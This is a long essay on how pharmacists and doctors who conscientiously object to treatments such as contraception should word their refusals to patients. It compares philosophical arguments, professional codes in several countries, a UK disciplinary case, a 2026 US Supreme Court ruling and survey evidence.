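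Candour does require more than disclosure when the clinician thinks a treatment is bad for the patient's health. Curlin and Tollefsen consider health objective and count abortion among the practices that conflict with it. A pharmacist who shared this view might tell the woman that contraception interferes with a healthy function of her body. Unlike "Think about how you want to live", this would be a recommendation from someone whose job is health, and she could treat it as one even if she found it unconvincing.

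Keeping a moral opinion to oneself is dishonest only if it misleads someone who needs to know. In *Professional Conscientious Objection in Medicine with Attention to Referral* (2010), the philosopher T.A. Cavanaugh defends objectors and even argues that they normally needn't refer patients elsewhere, but he wants them to announce their objections in advance to patients, colleagues and employers. He gives the example of a patient in Washington State, where assisted suicide had recently become legal. She might assume that her doctor would help her when the time came. If he tells her early that he won't, she can find another doctor. If he hasn't told her and she has come to rely on him, Cavanaugh thinks he must refer her if she insists.

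This is a good argument for disclosure. After a bare refusal, the woman at the counter can't tell whether she'll be refused again next month. The pharmacist could let her know by stating the objection in one sentence, and the pharmacy could have let her know before she left home by putting that sentence on its website. Adding a lecture wouldn't help her plan.

### The doctor who argues about values

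Many doctors think moral persuasion is part of their job, and a well-known paper supports them. *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) compares four ideals. A paternalistic doctor decides what is best for the patient and steers her towards it. An informative doctor gives her the facts and carries out whatever she chooses. An interpretive doctor helps her work out what she already values. A deliberative doctor, the ideal Emanuel and Emanuel prefer, discusses with her which values she *ought* to hold, as a teacher or friend would.

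They illustrate the models with a 43-year-old woman, recently divorced and back at work, who has a breast tumour that hasn't reached her lymph nodes. The informative doctor tells her that about 80 per cent of patients survive ten years with either mastectomy or a smaller operation followed by radiation. The deliberative doctor recommends radiation, then urges her to join a chemotherapy trial. One reason is the quality of care in a trial. Another is altruism, because women who volunteered for earlier studies spared her generation routine mastectomies, and she could do something similar for the women after her.

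The doctor in this example gives the patient moral advice she hasn't asked for, about what she owes to other women, and Emanuel and Emanuel present this as good medicine. So critics of the lecture can't say that moral persuasion never belongs in a professional's role, even though the complaint about standing to blame might suggest it.

Under the model, though, the doctor may discuss only "health-related values" and may not go beyond persuasion. The first limit might not exclude the pharmacist, because Emanuel and Emanuel define health-related values as those that affect, or are affected by, the patient's disease and treatment. A conviction about contraception plausibly affects whether someone takes a contraceptive.

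The pharmacist has more trouble meeting the rest of the model. The deliberative doctor speaks "knowing the patient and wishing what is best". She draws out the patient's values before recommending anything, and in the example she mentions that she has no part in the trial, so that the patient can judge her advice. The pharmacist doesn't know the woman and hasn't asked her anything. The woman came to collect a medicine she had already discussed with whoever prescribed it.

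The deliberative doctor also carries out what the patient finally chooses, even if she fails to persuade the patient, whereas an objector has declined before the conversation starts. Curlin and Tollefsen report that in 2017 Ezekiel Emanuel himself argued, with Ronit Stahl, that doctors who can't accept the profession's limits on conscientious refusal should choose a field such as radiology or leave medicine.

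A family doctor comes closer to fitting the model. Suppose he opposes abortion, and a woman he has looked after for ten years consults him while she is undecided about a pregnancy. He could reasonably ask what matters to her and then say what he thinks, but he should first tell her that he doesn't arrange abortions and that a colleague does. Otherwise she might mistake his refusal for the outcome of their discussion, or think she has to persuade him to get the referral.

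### Conviction and its proper audience

People tend to admire the quiet objector who asks only to be left alone. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee disagrees. In her book *Conscience and Conviction* (2012), she argues that someone who breaks a law openly, hoping to change minds, is more conscientious than someone who privately declines to obey. She sets four conditions for a sincere moral conviction:

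1. Consistency: you avoid the conduct you think wrong, as far as you can.
2. Universality: you judge other people's conduct by the same standard.
3. Non-evasion: you accept the risks of living by your conviction.
4. Dialogue: you are willing to give others your reasons and discuss them.

Brownlee (2015), in *Reply to Critics*, derives the fourth condition from the second. She argues that if we see someone doing what we believe is wrong and say nothing, our judgement has no practical force. She considers a religious doctor who quietly refuses to perform abortions for rape victims, and calls him "probably morally self-indulgent" because he is evasive and won't discuss his view with others. On this account, a pharmacist who says only "I won't be filling this one" looks worse than one who speaks up.

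Delmas (2015), in *False Convictions and True Conscience*, doubts that a conviction must meet all of Brownlee's conditions. She argues that Soviet dissidents who kept quiet for fear of the gulag had convictions, and that an opponent of abortion who declines to judge women who have abortions has them too. Delmas also shows how far Brownlee's book relaxes the conditions. People must appreciate the reasons for communicating their convictions and intend to do so unless the burden is too great. They needn't act on their beliefs at every opportunity or at the risk of offending friends and relatives. If the risk of offending relatives is a good enough reason to keep quiet, a stranger's urgent need for medicine should be one too.

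Even if Brownlee is right that the pharmacist should speak to somebody, her two everyday examples suggest different listeners. In the first, we see a parent feeding Smarties to a baby and should say something to the parent. In the second, someone instructs us to fire an employee without cause, and we should question the instruction. The pharmacist can claim to be in both situations, since he thinks the woman is doing wrong and his job requires him to help her.

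It is hard for a pharmacist to have a dialogue with the woman at a counter. Brownlee's book defines dialogue as "a sustained purposive conversation" in which people try to reach a common understanding, and she expects the speaker to be open to being wrong. A pharmacist who wanted that might ask the woman if she would like to discuss his objection, and accept it if she said no. The lecturing pharmacist asks her no questions and ends by telling her "don't take this pill".

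His employer is a more suitable audience, partly because of the condition about risk. Brownlee's model of conviction is the Thomas More of Robert Bolt's play, who gave up his office and eventually his life rather than endorse Henry VIII's claim to head the English church. A pharmacist who tells his manager that the chain shouldn't stock emergency contraception may damage his career. Saying so to a customer who needs his cooperation takes much less courage.

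He can also address the public. In Brownlee's account, civil disobedients direct their protest at a "relevantly placed audience" (quoted in Delmas). For pharmacy policy, that audience is the legislators, regulators and voters who can change it. Berlinger (2007), in *Martin Luther at the Bedside*, regrets the habit of casting the refusing professional as Luther, alone against authority. She endorses the view that open discussion of professionals' moral objections is a *communal* responsibility that puts the needs of the suffering person first.

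### Justifying the objection to a tribunal

In *Reasons, reasonability and establishing conscientious objector status in medicine*, the philosopher Robert Card (2016) argues that a professional should get an exemption only after someone has formally assessed the reasons for it. Card, quoted in Wicclair's *Reasonable Accommodation* (2019), reasons that moral beliefs are only as good as their justification, so a system that protects people for acting on such beliefs has to examine that justification. He requires the objector's beliefs to be sincere, reasonable, consistent with the evidence and free of discrimination. A pharmacist who refused Plan B because he thought it expelled a fertilized egg would fail the evidence requirement. The invented pharmacist, who objects to contraception itself, might pass.

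Doug McConnell's *Assessing Public Reason Approaches to Conscientious Objection in Healthcare* (2024) describes a scheme in which objectors would appear before a tribunal, and successful claims would go on a public record so that patients and employers could plan around them. McConnell supports a similar scheme, with a test that excludes disrespectful beliefs as well as false ones. A pharmacist who told the tribunal that women treat children "as a mess to clean up" would therefore weaken his case.

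The bioethicist Massimo Reichlin objects, as McConnell reports, that making each professional plead individually is unfair. He would have public policy decide which services people may refuse. Others doubt that a board could judge such pleas. *Philosophical Failure and the Reasonability View of Conscientious Objection* (2023) examines whether reason can adjudicate metaphysical or religious claims at all, and "my faith teaches that sex should stay open to the chance of a child" is a claim of that kind. Alon Harel, reviewing *Conscience and Conviction*, complains that Brownlee neglects people who are still struggling towards a conviction and aren't ready to share it. Someone in that position, such as a newly qualified pharmacist who feels uneasy about the pill but can't yet say why, would have little to tell a board.

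None of these objections gives the pharmacist a reason to justify his refusal to the patient instead. She cannot exempt him, and Card's tribunal would have heard his reasons before she reached the counter.

Card, however, puts the burden of justification on professionals because they already have a duty to serve their patients. If the duty is owed to the patient, she has a good claim to know why the pharmacist isn't performing it, which supports giving her a reason. But she can choose not to use that claim. If she would rather have her pill and go home, the pharmacist doesn't honour her claim by explaining himself anyway.

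### Silence, complicity and fraternal correction

A pharmacist may also feel that staying silent makes him complicit in the wrong. Wicclair sets out seven questions that Daniel Sulmasy uses to judge how far people may cooperate with an act they consider immoral. They include how necessary their help is, how close they are to the act, whether they are under duress and whether they have a good enough reason to help. Another concerns "scandal", which here means leading others to believe that they approve. A pharmacist who cheerfully passes the prescription to his colleague might give the woman that impression.

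One sentence of disclosure is enough to remove the false impression. A lecture would also remove it, but it wouldn't make the pharmacist's help less necessary or put him further from the act. If passing on the prescription is wrong, it is wrong whether or not he scolds the patient first, and scolding her only makes it clearer that he knew it was wrong. An objector who believes that passing it on is wrong should take Cavanaugh's position, which is to refuse to refer but return the prescription and make sure the patient knows that the treatment is legal and that other professionals may provide it.

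Christians can draw on a more demanding idea, fraternal correction, which is the duty to help another person out of sin by admonishing them. Thomas Aquinas devoted a question of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae* to it, available in English as New Advent's *Question 33. Fraternal correction*. He calls correction an act of charity, comparable to giving alms but aimed at a person's virtue instead of their material needs. He also considers it a duty, quoting Augustine: "You become worse than the sinner if you fail to correct him."

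This argument responds directly to the complaint about meddling. Aquinas says that anyone with charity and sound judgement, not just a priest or friend, may offer charitable correction, even to a superior. A pharmacist who accepts his view can say that the woman's soul is his business, and that keeping quiet for fear of annoying her would be cowardly. Aquinas agrees that staying silent out of fear of what others think can be a sin.

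He limits the duty, however. He explains that commands *not* to do something bind at all times, because a wrong act is wrong wherever it happens, while commands to do good bind only when a person can do it "where, when, and how it ought to be done". The pharmacist's two beliefs therefore don't have equal force even in his own tradition. If selling contraception is a sin, the pharmacist must never sell it, but even if correcting sinners is a duty, he must still judge whether this is the time and place.

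Correction aims to improve the other person, so a refuser mainly has to judge whether it will. Following Augustine, Aquinas thinks it can be meritorious to hold back while waiting for a suitable moment, or for fear of making the person worse. A catechism of the *Summa*, reposted as *Is there a certain kind of almsdeed which is in particular important* (2019), says to correct someone only with proper respect and where there is hope of amendment. A hurried stranger who hears that she is treating a child as a mess is unlikely to change, and more likely to decide that religious people are unkind.

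Aquinas also distinguishes between people with a special responsibility for someone's soul, who must seek that person out, and everybody else, who should correct the faults they come across without becoming "spies on the lives of others". The pharmacist has come across a prescription, and would have to pry to learn whether there was any fault behind it. Aquinas also warns against the pride of a rebuker who sets himself above his neighbour. Again following Augustine, he says that when we have to find fault, we should first ask whether we have been guilty of the same thing, so that we speak out of pity.

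A pharmacist who believes the pill kills an embryo wants to protect someone other than the patient. Aquinas treats correction for the sake of others as a matter of justice, and leaves it to people in authority, who can punish as well as warn. The pharmacist could appeal to a duty of rescue instead, but that duty would also require him to keep the patient from getting the pill if he could, which would make him what Wicclair calls an obstructor rather than an objector.

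### If the patient asks why

The arguments support telling patients more than MacLean wanted when she advised that a patient need never notice a refusal. Candour and the worry about false approval both favour disclosure. A patient's claim to be told why a professional won't serve her supports giving a reason on request. So does a weaker version of Brownlee's dialogue. Brownlee quotes the philosopher Christopher Cowley, who says that More and Rosa Parks were "willing to explain their position to anyone who sincerely wanted to know". None of the arguments entitles a stranger at a counter to lecture a patient who hasn't asked. The deliberative model and fraternal correction come closest to doing so, but the deliberative model requires someone who knows the patient, and fraternal correction requires someone with reason to think she will listen.

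Cavanaugh, who argues for wide rights of refusal, reaches much the same rule. He writes that objectors must offer patients an explanation and give those who want one "a considerate and considered answer". This doesn't entitle objectors to "pontificate", and they shouldn't make "captive audiences" of patients who aren't interested. Objectors should object to the act requested, not to the person requesting it, and should mention that other professionals disagree. They must also take special care to keep the exchange confidential, which at a busy counter may mean lowering their voices or leaving the explanation for later.

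The pharmacist in the invented case could follow this rule without hiding anything. He would tell the woman that his colleague will fill the prescription in about ten minutes and that he has a moral objection to supplying it himself. If she asked why, he might answer, "I believe sex should stay open to the chance of a child. Plenty of pharmacists disagree, including the one who'll be helping you." If she said she'd rather not discuss it, he would say no more about it.

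She might also ask him whether he thinks *she* is doing something wrong. He could decline to answer, since she has no special claim to his opinion of her. He could also say, "Yes, I do, but it's your decision." That is a moral judgement and may hurt her, but it would be an honest answer to a question she asked, given when she already knew that her medicine was on its way.

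## Applying professional rules to the words of a refusal

Professional codes are more consistent about whether to judge patients than about whether to tell them the reason for a refusal. Australia's code appears to require a pharmacist to say something like "I have a moral objection to supplying this", while Ontario's forbids it. Several codes forbid adding that the patient is doing wrong, and none recommends it.

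Most codes don't cover the wording of a refusal. For *Conscientious objection in pharmacist codes of ethics* (2025), Wong, Scahill and colleagues searched for pharmacists' codes in the 38 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, and found 24 in English. Twelve dealt with conscientious objection, explicitly or implicitly, and eleven of those stressed continuity of care. Only four of the twelve clauses that Wong and colleagues reprint, those from Australia, Ontario, British Columbia and Britain, govern what a pharmacist who refuses tells the patient beyond where else to go. The others mostly require pharmacists to warn their managers and arrange cover, which leaves the same gap as Brock's compromise.

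Wong and colleagues conclude that codes which explicitly permit objection also require pharmacists to tell patients about it. This is true of Australia's code, but Ontario's lets pharmacists object only if they do not tell the patient about the objection.

### Silence

The Ontario College of Pharmacists (2024), which licenses pharmacists in the Canadian province, approved a policy on conscientious objectors in December 2024. The policy rests on a standard in the college's code under which pharmacists who refuse must make sure they do not convey "(directly or indirectly) their conscientious objection to the patient". The 2015 version, which Wong and colleagues reprint, prohibited only conveying it "directly". Under that version, a pharmacist could have complied while sighing at the prescription or saying he would rather a colleague handled it. The newer wording plausibly prohibits both.

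The same policy also forbids objectors to convey "any personal moral judgement about a patient's identity, beliefs, expression, or characteristics". It forbids all pharmacists to promote their "spiritual, secular, or religious beliefs" to patients or impose them. Because the rule includes secular beliefs, it also covers a pharmacist who lectures a mother of six about overpopulation.

An objector who doesn't tell the patient about the objection still has to tell the manager, who needs a procedure that gets patients to a willing provider in time. In a well-run Ontario pharmacy, the objector in the invented case could say "My colleague will look after you," and the woman might never learn that anyone had refused her.

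British Columbia's wording is looser. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *How does conscientious objection work in pharmacy practice?* states that objectors "do not discuss their personal beliefs" or ask patients to disclose or justify theirs, and that their care must be nonjudgmental. A pharmacist might argue that disclosing a belief in one sentence isn't discussing it, but he couldn't say the same about explaining what his faith teaches.

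Silence is attractive because it spares the patient from hearing a stranger's disapproval. It also protects her privacy in a queue and gives her no reason to defend herself the way Nicole Arteaga did.

The drawback is that she may leave with a false idea of what happened, and so have no reason to choose a different pharmacy next month. British Columbia doesn't require objectors to refer patients, only to cooperate in a transfer of care that the patient starts. Someone who doesn't know why she is leaving empty-handed may not know that she needs to start one. The college partly addresses this by expecting pharmacies to have a process for directing patients elsewhere, and by requiring the objector to give patients enough information and help if that process fails.

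Ontario's standard has no exception for a patient who asks why the pharmacist is refusing, so a truthful answer would breach it. A pharmacist who won't lie can say something like "I'm not able to help with this one, but my colleague is", which is vague enough to comply with the standard and will satisfy most people if the colleague is there. A pharmacist working alone would find this much harder, because he would have to arrange a transfer across town without explaining why he won't supply a drug he has in stock.

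### Disclosure without judgement

The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, has no authority over pharmacists, but it has written in more detail than the pharmacy regulators about how to word a refusal. Under its current guidance, *Personal beliefs and medical practice*, a doctor who objects to a treatment must tell the patient that he doesn't provide it, "being careful not to cause distress". He "may wish to mention the reason", but he "must be careful not to imply any judgement of the patient". He must also tell her that she has a right to discuss the treatment with a doctor who doesn't share his objection, and make sure she knows enough to arrange that discussion.

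The word "imply" makes the GMC's ban hard to interpret. If, as Bayles argues, any moral reason implies a judgement of the patient, a strict reading of the ban would cancel the permission to give such a reason. The GMC presumably means something narrower, that doctors should keep their reasons about themselves. A doctor could then say "I don't take part in abortions because of my faith" but not "I don't take part in killing children", although both sentences are grammatically about the doctor.

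The GMC also forbids doctors from expressing judgement through their choice of which patients to refuse. A doctor may decline to prescribe contraception to all patients, but he may not prescribe it to married women and refuse it to unmarried women. An unmarried patient whose married sister got the prescription could work out what the doctor thought of her, however politely he refused.

Australia's code, as Wong and colleagues quote it, gives pharmacists less choice than British doctors, who decide whether to mention their objection. The pharmacist "informs the patient when exercising the right to decline" a service on grounds of conscience, and helps her continue her care. The clause might mean only that he must tell her he is declining, but the more natural reading is that he must tell her the refusal is one of conscience. On that reading, an Australian patient hears about the objection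 whether or not she wants to.

Britain's pharmacists once had a plainer rule. Under a 2001 code, pharmacists whose beliefs prevented them from providing a service "must not condemn or criticise the patient", and they or a member of staff had to tell the patient where else to go. The rule neither required nor forbade disclosure. (Wong and colleagues list the code under the General Pharmaceutical Council, which began its work years later.)

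The present regulator's wording is vaguer. The GPhC's *Religion, personal values and beliefs* (2019), which deals with emergency contraception, requires pharmacists to recognise their own values and beliefs but "not impose them on other people". A pharmacist who told a woman that her request was wrong and then fetched his colleague could say that he had imposed nothing, since she went home with the pill, but he couldn't deny that he had criticised her.

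Telling a patient about a conscientious objection is honest and helps the patient plan, but it may also hurt them. Doctors used to have to explain that they had an objection, but in 2024 the GMC revised its core guidance, *Good medical practice*, to leave this to their discretion. According to its *Public consultation on Personal beliefs and medical practice guidance* (2026), the GMC made the change because of feedback about how patients react when they hear about a doctor's personal beliefs. The GMC gives no figures, so we can't tell how many patients complained, or whether a refusal without an explanation would have upset them just as much.

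It is odd to let doctors decide whether patients hear the reason for a refusal, because the doctor is the one with the objection and may be keen to share it or to avoid an awkward moment. If the doctor waited for the patient to ask, the patient would decide.

### Openness

The American Academy of Family Physicians adopted its position on pharmacists in 2005, while Congress was hearing evidence about refusals. The academy's *Pharmacists' Right of Conscientious Objection* (2019) supports reasonable accommodation of objectors but calls for "transparency and timeliness". A refusal "must be immediately discussed with the patient", the prescribing doctor should also be told, and the pharmacist should make every effort to transfer the prescription.

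Doctors wrote this statement about another profession, and no pharmacist can lose a licence for ignoring it. It also reflects a prescriber's concerns. A doctor who learns promptly that a pharmacist has refused a prescription can phone another pharmacy, while one who never hears of it will assume that the patient took the drug. The pharmacist is supposed to discuss the refusal, but nothing in the statement stops him from going on to discuss his beliefs.

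The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists' ethics opinion *The Limits of Conscientious Refusal in Reproductive Medicine* (2007) says physicians who depart from standard practice for reasons of conscience must give potential patients "accurate and prior notice of their personal moral commitments". The opinion, which some doctors reject, would also limit refusals that amount to "an imposition of religious or moral beliefs on patients", and it requires the information patients receive to be accurate and unbiased.

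The advantage of advance notice over any wording at the counter is that it isn't addressed to anyone in particular. A woman who reads on a clinic's website that one of its doctors doesn't prescribe contraception can book with another. She may dislike the doctor's view, but she didn't hear it from someone who had just looked at her prescription. Advance notice also fits Cavanaugh's argument for candour better than other forms of disclosure do.

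Advance notice works less well for emergencies. Someone who needs a pill within hours will go to the nearest open pharmacy, probably without checking its website. If she learns of the objection only at the till, the disclosure hurts her and comes too late for her to plan around it. "Personal moral commitments" is also a broad phrase. A patient needs to know which services a doctor won't provide, but doesn't need to know his views on the sanctity of life.

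### The six refusals under the three approaches

The table applies each set of rules to the invented pharmacist as though he were bound by them. In every version, his colleague fills the prescription within ten minutes, so the pharmacist meets the access requirements and the verdicts depend only on what he says.

| Version | Silence (Ontario, British Columbia) | Disclosure without judgement (GMC, Australia) | Openness (AAFP, ACOG) |
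|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Passes, unless "I won't" gives the objection away | Passes under the GMC's guidance, probably fails in Australia | Falls short for the AAFP; passes for ACOG only with earlier notice |
| Disclosure | Fails in Ontario, arguable in British Columbia | Passes | Passes, though ACOG would want it earlier |
| Disclosure with a reason | Fails | Passes if the reason stays about the pharmacist | Passes, though ACOG would want it earlier |
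| Moral judgement | Fails | Fails under the GMC's guidance; Australia's clause doesn't cover it | The AAFP's statement doesn't cover it; doubtful for ACOG |
| Moral lecture | Fails | Fails under the GMC's guidance; Australia's clause doesn't cover it | The AAFP's statement doesn't cover it; probably fails for ACOG |
| Shaming | Fails | Fails under the GMC's guidance; Australia's clause doesn't cover it | The AAFP's statement doesn't cover it; probably fails for ACOG |

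Almost all the disagreement is in the top three rows. In the bottom three, no rule clearly permits what the pharmacist says, and the gaps come from short texts about other subjects. Australia's clause and the AAFP's statement are about keeping patients informed, and reading them as permission to scold would be perverse.

Britain's 2001 rule gives the simplest division of the table. It allows bare refusal and both kinds of disclosure, but not judgement, lecture or shaming. The arguments about standing and unequal power support roughly the same line. Few patients told "What you're asking for is wrong" would feel a difference between criticism of the request and criticism of themselves, though a pharmacist might insist there is one.

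Someone drafting a new rule could borrow from all three approaches. The pharmacy would publish a list of services that some staff don't provide. At the counter, an objecting pharmacist would say only that a colleague will help, and would answer briefly and honestly if the patient asked why. Ontario's standard rules out that last step. A new rule could also require the pharmacist to mention the willing colleague first, which none of the existing rules does.

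### The GMC's proposed changes

The GMC consulted from 19 March to 11 June 2026 on the first major revision of its guidance since 2013. The GMC's *Revised Personal beliefs and medical practice guidance draft for consultation* keeps the main rule on wording, that a doctor may mention the reason for an objection but must "take care not to imply any judgement of the patient". It adds that the doctor must do so "sensitively" and "should be prepared to explain" that the refusal is due to a conscientious objection. This is closer to giving the reason only when the patient asks, though the GMC doesn't say outright that the doctor should wait for a question.

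The most disputed change concerns talk about beliefs in general. At present, doctors may discuss their own beliefs if the patient asks directly or "indicates they would welcome such a discussion". The draft drops the second condition because the GMC found in its research that signs of welcome "aren't always clear". Suppose a patient facing surgery mentions that her church is praying for her. Under the present rule, a doctor who shares her faith might reasonably take that as an invitation to discuss his own beliefs. Under the draft, he would have to keep the conversation relevant to her care and, if she asked what he believed, answer without breaching professional boundaries.

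The draft is also firmer about notice and access. Doctors currently have to do their best to tell patients about an objection in advance, and under the draft they "must take steps" to do so. If no reasonable alternative is available, a doctor would have to provide the treatment whatever his beliefs, unless the law gives him a right to refuse, as it does for abortion and IVF.

The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, replied that the restrictions on acting on personal beliefs were ambiguous. It asked for specific examples of when a doctor may and may not talk to a patient about faith (Pulse, *BMA calls for greater clarity for GPs in GMC 'personal beliefs' guidance*). It had recently published its own advice on expressing personal beliefs at work and in public (Tonkin, 2026, *BMA releases guidance on how to balance freedom of expression*).

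The British Islamic Medical Association (BIMA, 2026) objected more strongly. It complained that the GMC never defines "imposing beliefs", and called the loss of the "welcomes" wording "especially concerning", because patients may show in subtle or culturally specific ways that they are open to talking about faith. It also argued that vague standards are riskier for ethnic minority doctors, who already face a disproportionate share of referrals for disciplinary investigation.

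BIMA is right that "impose" is vague. It could mean anything from refusing treatment to wearing a headscarf, and the older British rule against condemning or criticising patients shows that a regulator can be more exact. BIMA's fear that the draft will exclude faith from medical care is less convincing, because the GMC would still let doctors ask about a patient's beliefs when finding out what matters to her. A Muslim doctor could ask a dying Muslim patient how his faith affects his treatment, and plan the care around the answer, without describing his own faith.

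Other respondents were divided over whether the rules would work. The Royal College of General Practitioners agreed that the draft's advice on talking to patients about beliefs was clear, helpful and achievable. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, disagreed on all three counts. Its *Submission to the GMC's consultation on Personal beliefs and medical practice guidance* (2026) objected to "distress" as a test of a doctor's conduct, calling the word too subjective.

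That objection has some force, since patients differ in what upsets them. *Good medical practice* already contains a better test. It forbids doctors to express beliefs in ways that exploit a patient's vulnerability or "could reasonably cause them distress", so the test is what a sensible doctor would have foreseen. The draft guidance refers to that paragraph, but its own list of conditions simply requires doctors not to cause patients distress.

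Respondents were also uneasy about advance notice. MPS feared that doctors would feel obliged to declare beliefs that don't affect anyone's care, and thought many objections were better handled face to face. The RCGP (2026) pointed out that doctors might think the draft required them to cite conscience as the reason they don't provide a service. A practice could avoid this by publishing a simple list of the services each doctor provides. Patients would then know where to book, and doctors could explain their reasons to anyone who asked.

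No final text exists yet. The GMC is still reviewing the consultation responses, according to its consultation page, *Personal beliefs and medical practice* (2026). When it opened the consultation, it promised a final version early in 2027, and the existing guidance applies until then.

### A warning over unwelcome faith talk

The case of Richard Scott, a Christian GP in Margate, shows how a regulator treats a doctor's words when it enforces these rules. In 2022 a 19-year-old man with a history of ADHD and poor mental health came to see Scott with his mother. Scott decided against antidepressants, discussed counselling, and then asked if he could approach the problem from what he called a third, spiritual angle. The patient agreed.

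Scott talked about his own faith, clasped the patient's hands in prayer and gave him a Bible as he left. The tribunal found that Scott had in effect told the young man to apologise to God for leaving him, according to *Tribunal* (2023) by the National Secular Society, a campaign group that had complained about Scott before. The patient testified that the conversation left him "taken aback" and "uneasy", according to Hurst's *Christian GP 'over-stepped boundaries' by praying with patient, tribunal rules* (2023). His mother complained two weeks later.

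The Medical Practitioners Tribunal Service, which hears cases against doctors, accepted that the patient had consented to a spiritual discussion. But it ruled that Scott had "overstepped the boundaries", because he should have checked that the patient was comfortable and didn't feel pressured to continue. It found misconduct, but not serious misconduct, and gave him a formal warning without restricting his practice. Pulse's *Praying GP given FTP warning but can continue to practise* prints the warning, which was for discussing his beliefs in a way that "was not patient centred" and caused distress, and for the hand-clasping and prayer.

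The warning concerns how Scott treated the patient during the conversation, not his decision about medication. Telling someone to apologise to God is both a moral judgement and advice to change course. The case was not entirely about words, because Scott also took the patient's hands, and it was not a conscientious refusal, since nobody suggested that he thought antidepressants immoral.

An earlier warning to Scott comes closer to punishing speech alone. In 2010 he talked about the benefits of Christianity towards the end of a consultation, and the patient complained. The GMC decided in 2012 that his actions "did not meet the standards required of a doctor", according to Christian Today's *Doctor given official warning over faith comments*. It warned him even though his practice's website had a general notice telling patients that the doctors might discuss spiritual matters. A doctor who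 announces his moral objections in advance may therefore still not be free to lecture the patients who come anyway.

The invented pharmacist would be in a weaker position than Scott was in 2022, because the woman at the counter has not agreed to anything. Scott asked first and got permission, and the tribunal still held that he had to keep checking. But the woman is not described as vulnerable in the way the young man in Scott's case was, and even there the penalty was mild. A British regulator would probably give a warning for one lecture rather than end the pharmacist's career.

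### Professional speech and the US Supreme Court

American pharmacists and doctors answer to state licensing boards, but the First Amendment limits what a state may punish them for saying. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado. State law forbade counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and support. Chiles only talks with her clients, without using drugs or physical techniques, and she argued that the state was telling her which opinions she could express to them.

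The lower courts had treated the ban as a rule about professional conduct and asked only whether it was reasonable. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, held that as applied to Chiles it restricted speech based on viewpoint. Courts must therefore apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive, under which the government must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Gorsuch added that a professional licence doesn't reduce a speaker's protection. According to SCOTUSblog, the Court strongly hinted that the ban would fail when it sent the case back to the lower courts.

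The ruling doesn't mention pharmacists, but under its reasoning some rules against lectures are more vulnerable than others. Suppose a state forbade pharmacists to tell patients that contraception is wrong. A pharmacist who approved of contraception could still call it a responsible choice, so the state would be silencing one side of an argument. Ontario's standard would have a similar problem if an American state copied it, because it stops pharmacists from revealing an objection but not approval.

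A rule against discussing one's own moral or religious beliefs with patients who haven't asked would be easier to defend, because it would apply to pharmacists who approve as well as those who object. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that viewpoint-neutral laws on what health professionals say would raise "a different and more difficult question". She suggested that such laws might not need to pass the strictest test, but left that question for another case.

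The justices also disagree about which rules are neutral. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, warned that the decision endangers state rules requiring "humane and dignified treatment" or forbidding professionals to treat patients "in a cruel manner". She argued that such standards inevitably favour some viewpoints over others. Kagan replied in a footnote that quite a few of the laws Jackson listed are viewpoint-neutral. A ban on shaming patients would probably resemble the rules on Jackson's list, so nobody can yet be sure it would stand.

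Gorsuch left a state little room to argue that it is regulating the supply of medicine and affects speech only incidentally. He confined the exception for incidental effects to speech bound up with a separately unlawful act, and to rules that have nothing to do with what the speaker is saying. A lecture on contraception, given while a colleague fills the prescription, seems to fit neither.

Chiles's clients came to talk, in conversations the Court repeatedly describes as voluntary, while the woman at the counter came for a pill. Because of this difference, a state could argue that it has a compelling interest in protecting patients who can't easily walk away from a moral lecture. That would be a better argument than Colorado's, although the Court has not said whether it would succeed.

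The safest law would regulate what the pharmacist does and leave his opinions alone. A state could require an objector to pass on the prescription, and tell the patient that he has done so, before he says anything else. The part about passing on the prescription would apply whatever he went on to say, and the patient would be free to leave before he said it. (The duty to tell her might still face a challenge, since the Court has also limited what states can make professionals say.)

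None of this directly affects private bodies, because the First Amendment restricts only the government. The AAFP and ACOG can keep their statements, and a chain such as Walgreens can still forbid its pharmacists from lecturing customers, subject to employment law.

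## Checking the rules against what professionals and patients report

Ontario's rules bar pharmacists from telling patients about their objections, while Australia's code appears to require them to do so. Each rule depends on a guess about how patients react to hearing of an objection, and the evidence is mostly indirect. Doctors have judged hypothetical colleagues, pharmacists have told interviewers what they would say, and women have described how it felt to ask for emergency contraception, usually from someone willing to supply it.

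### Refusing with a referral, silently or not

*Obstetrician-gynaecologists' opinions about conscientious refusal of a request for abortion* (Rasinski, Yoon and colleagues, 2011) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing speech alone. The researchers posted a questionnaire to 1,800 randomly chosen American obstetrician-gynaecologists and got 1,154 replies, a response rate of 66 per cent after excluding 40 ineligible doctors. The questionnaire described a hypothetical doctor who refused a patient's request for an elective abortion. The researchers varied whether the doctor referred the patient and whether the doctor disclosed the objection to her, then asked if the doctor had acted appropriately.

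When the doctor referred the patient, 70 per cent of respondents approved. Approval dropped to 51 per cent when the doctor disclosed the objection, and to 12 per cent when the doctor disclosed it and refused to refer. Across all versions, approval was 43 per cent.

The abstract does not make clear whether the 70 per cent covers only the doctor who referred silently or both doctors who referred. If it covers both, approval of the silent doctor must have been higher than 70 per cent. On either reading, disclosure lowered approval of a doctor who referred by at least 19 points.

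That comparison resembles the one at the pharmacy counter. The patient gets a referral whether or not the doctor gives the reason, so lost access can't easily explain why respondents thought less of the doctor who gave the reason. The match isn't perfect, because a patient with a referral still has to get an appointment, and respondents may have imagined different delays.

The researchers also varied only whether the patient learned of the doctor's objection, not whether the doctor called her request wrong or urged her to reconsider. Respondents who disliked the disclosure would presumably have disliked a lecture more, but the researchers did not ask them about one.

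Another question, apparently from the same survey, bears more directly on moral lectures. Yoon, Rasinski and Curlin (2010), in *Moral controversy, directive counsel, and the doctor's role*, asked obstetrician-gynaecologists whether a doctor should encourage patients to make the decision the doctor believes is best. Fifty-four per cent rejected this for typical medical decisions, and 78 per cent for morally controversial ones. Doctors who thought that more than one religion might hold the truth were more likely to reject it for controversial decisions, but no other trait the researchers examined made a significant difference.

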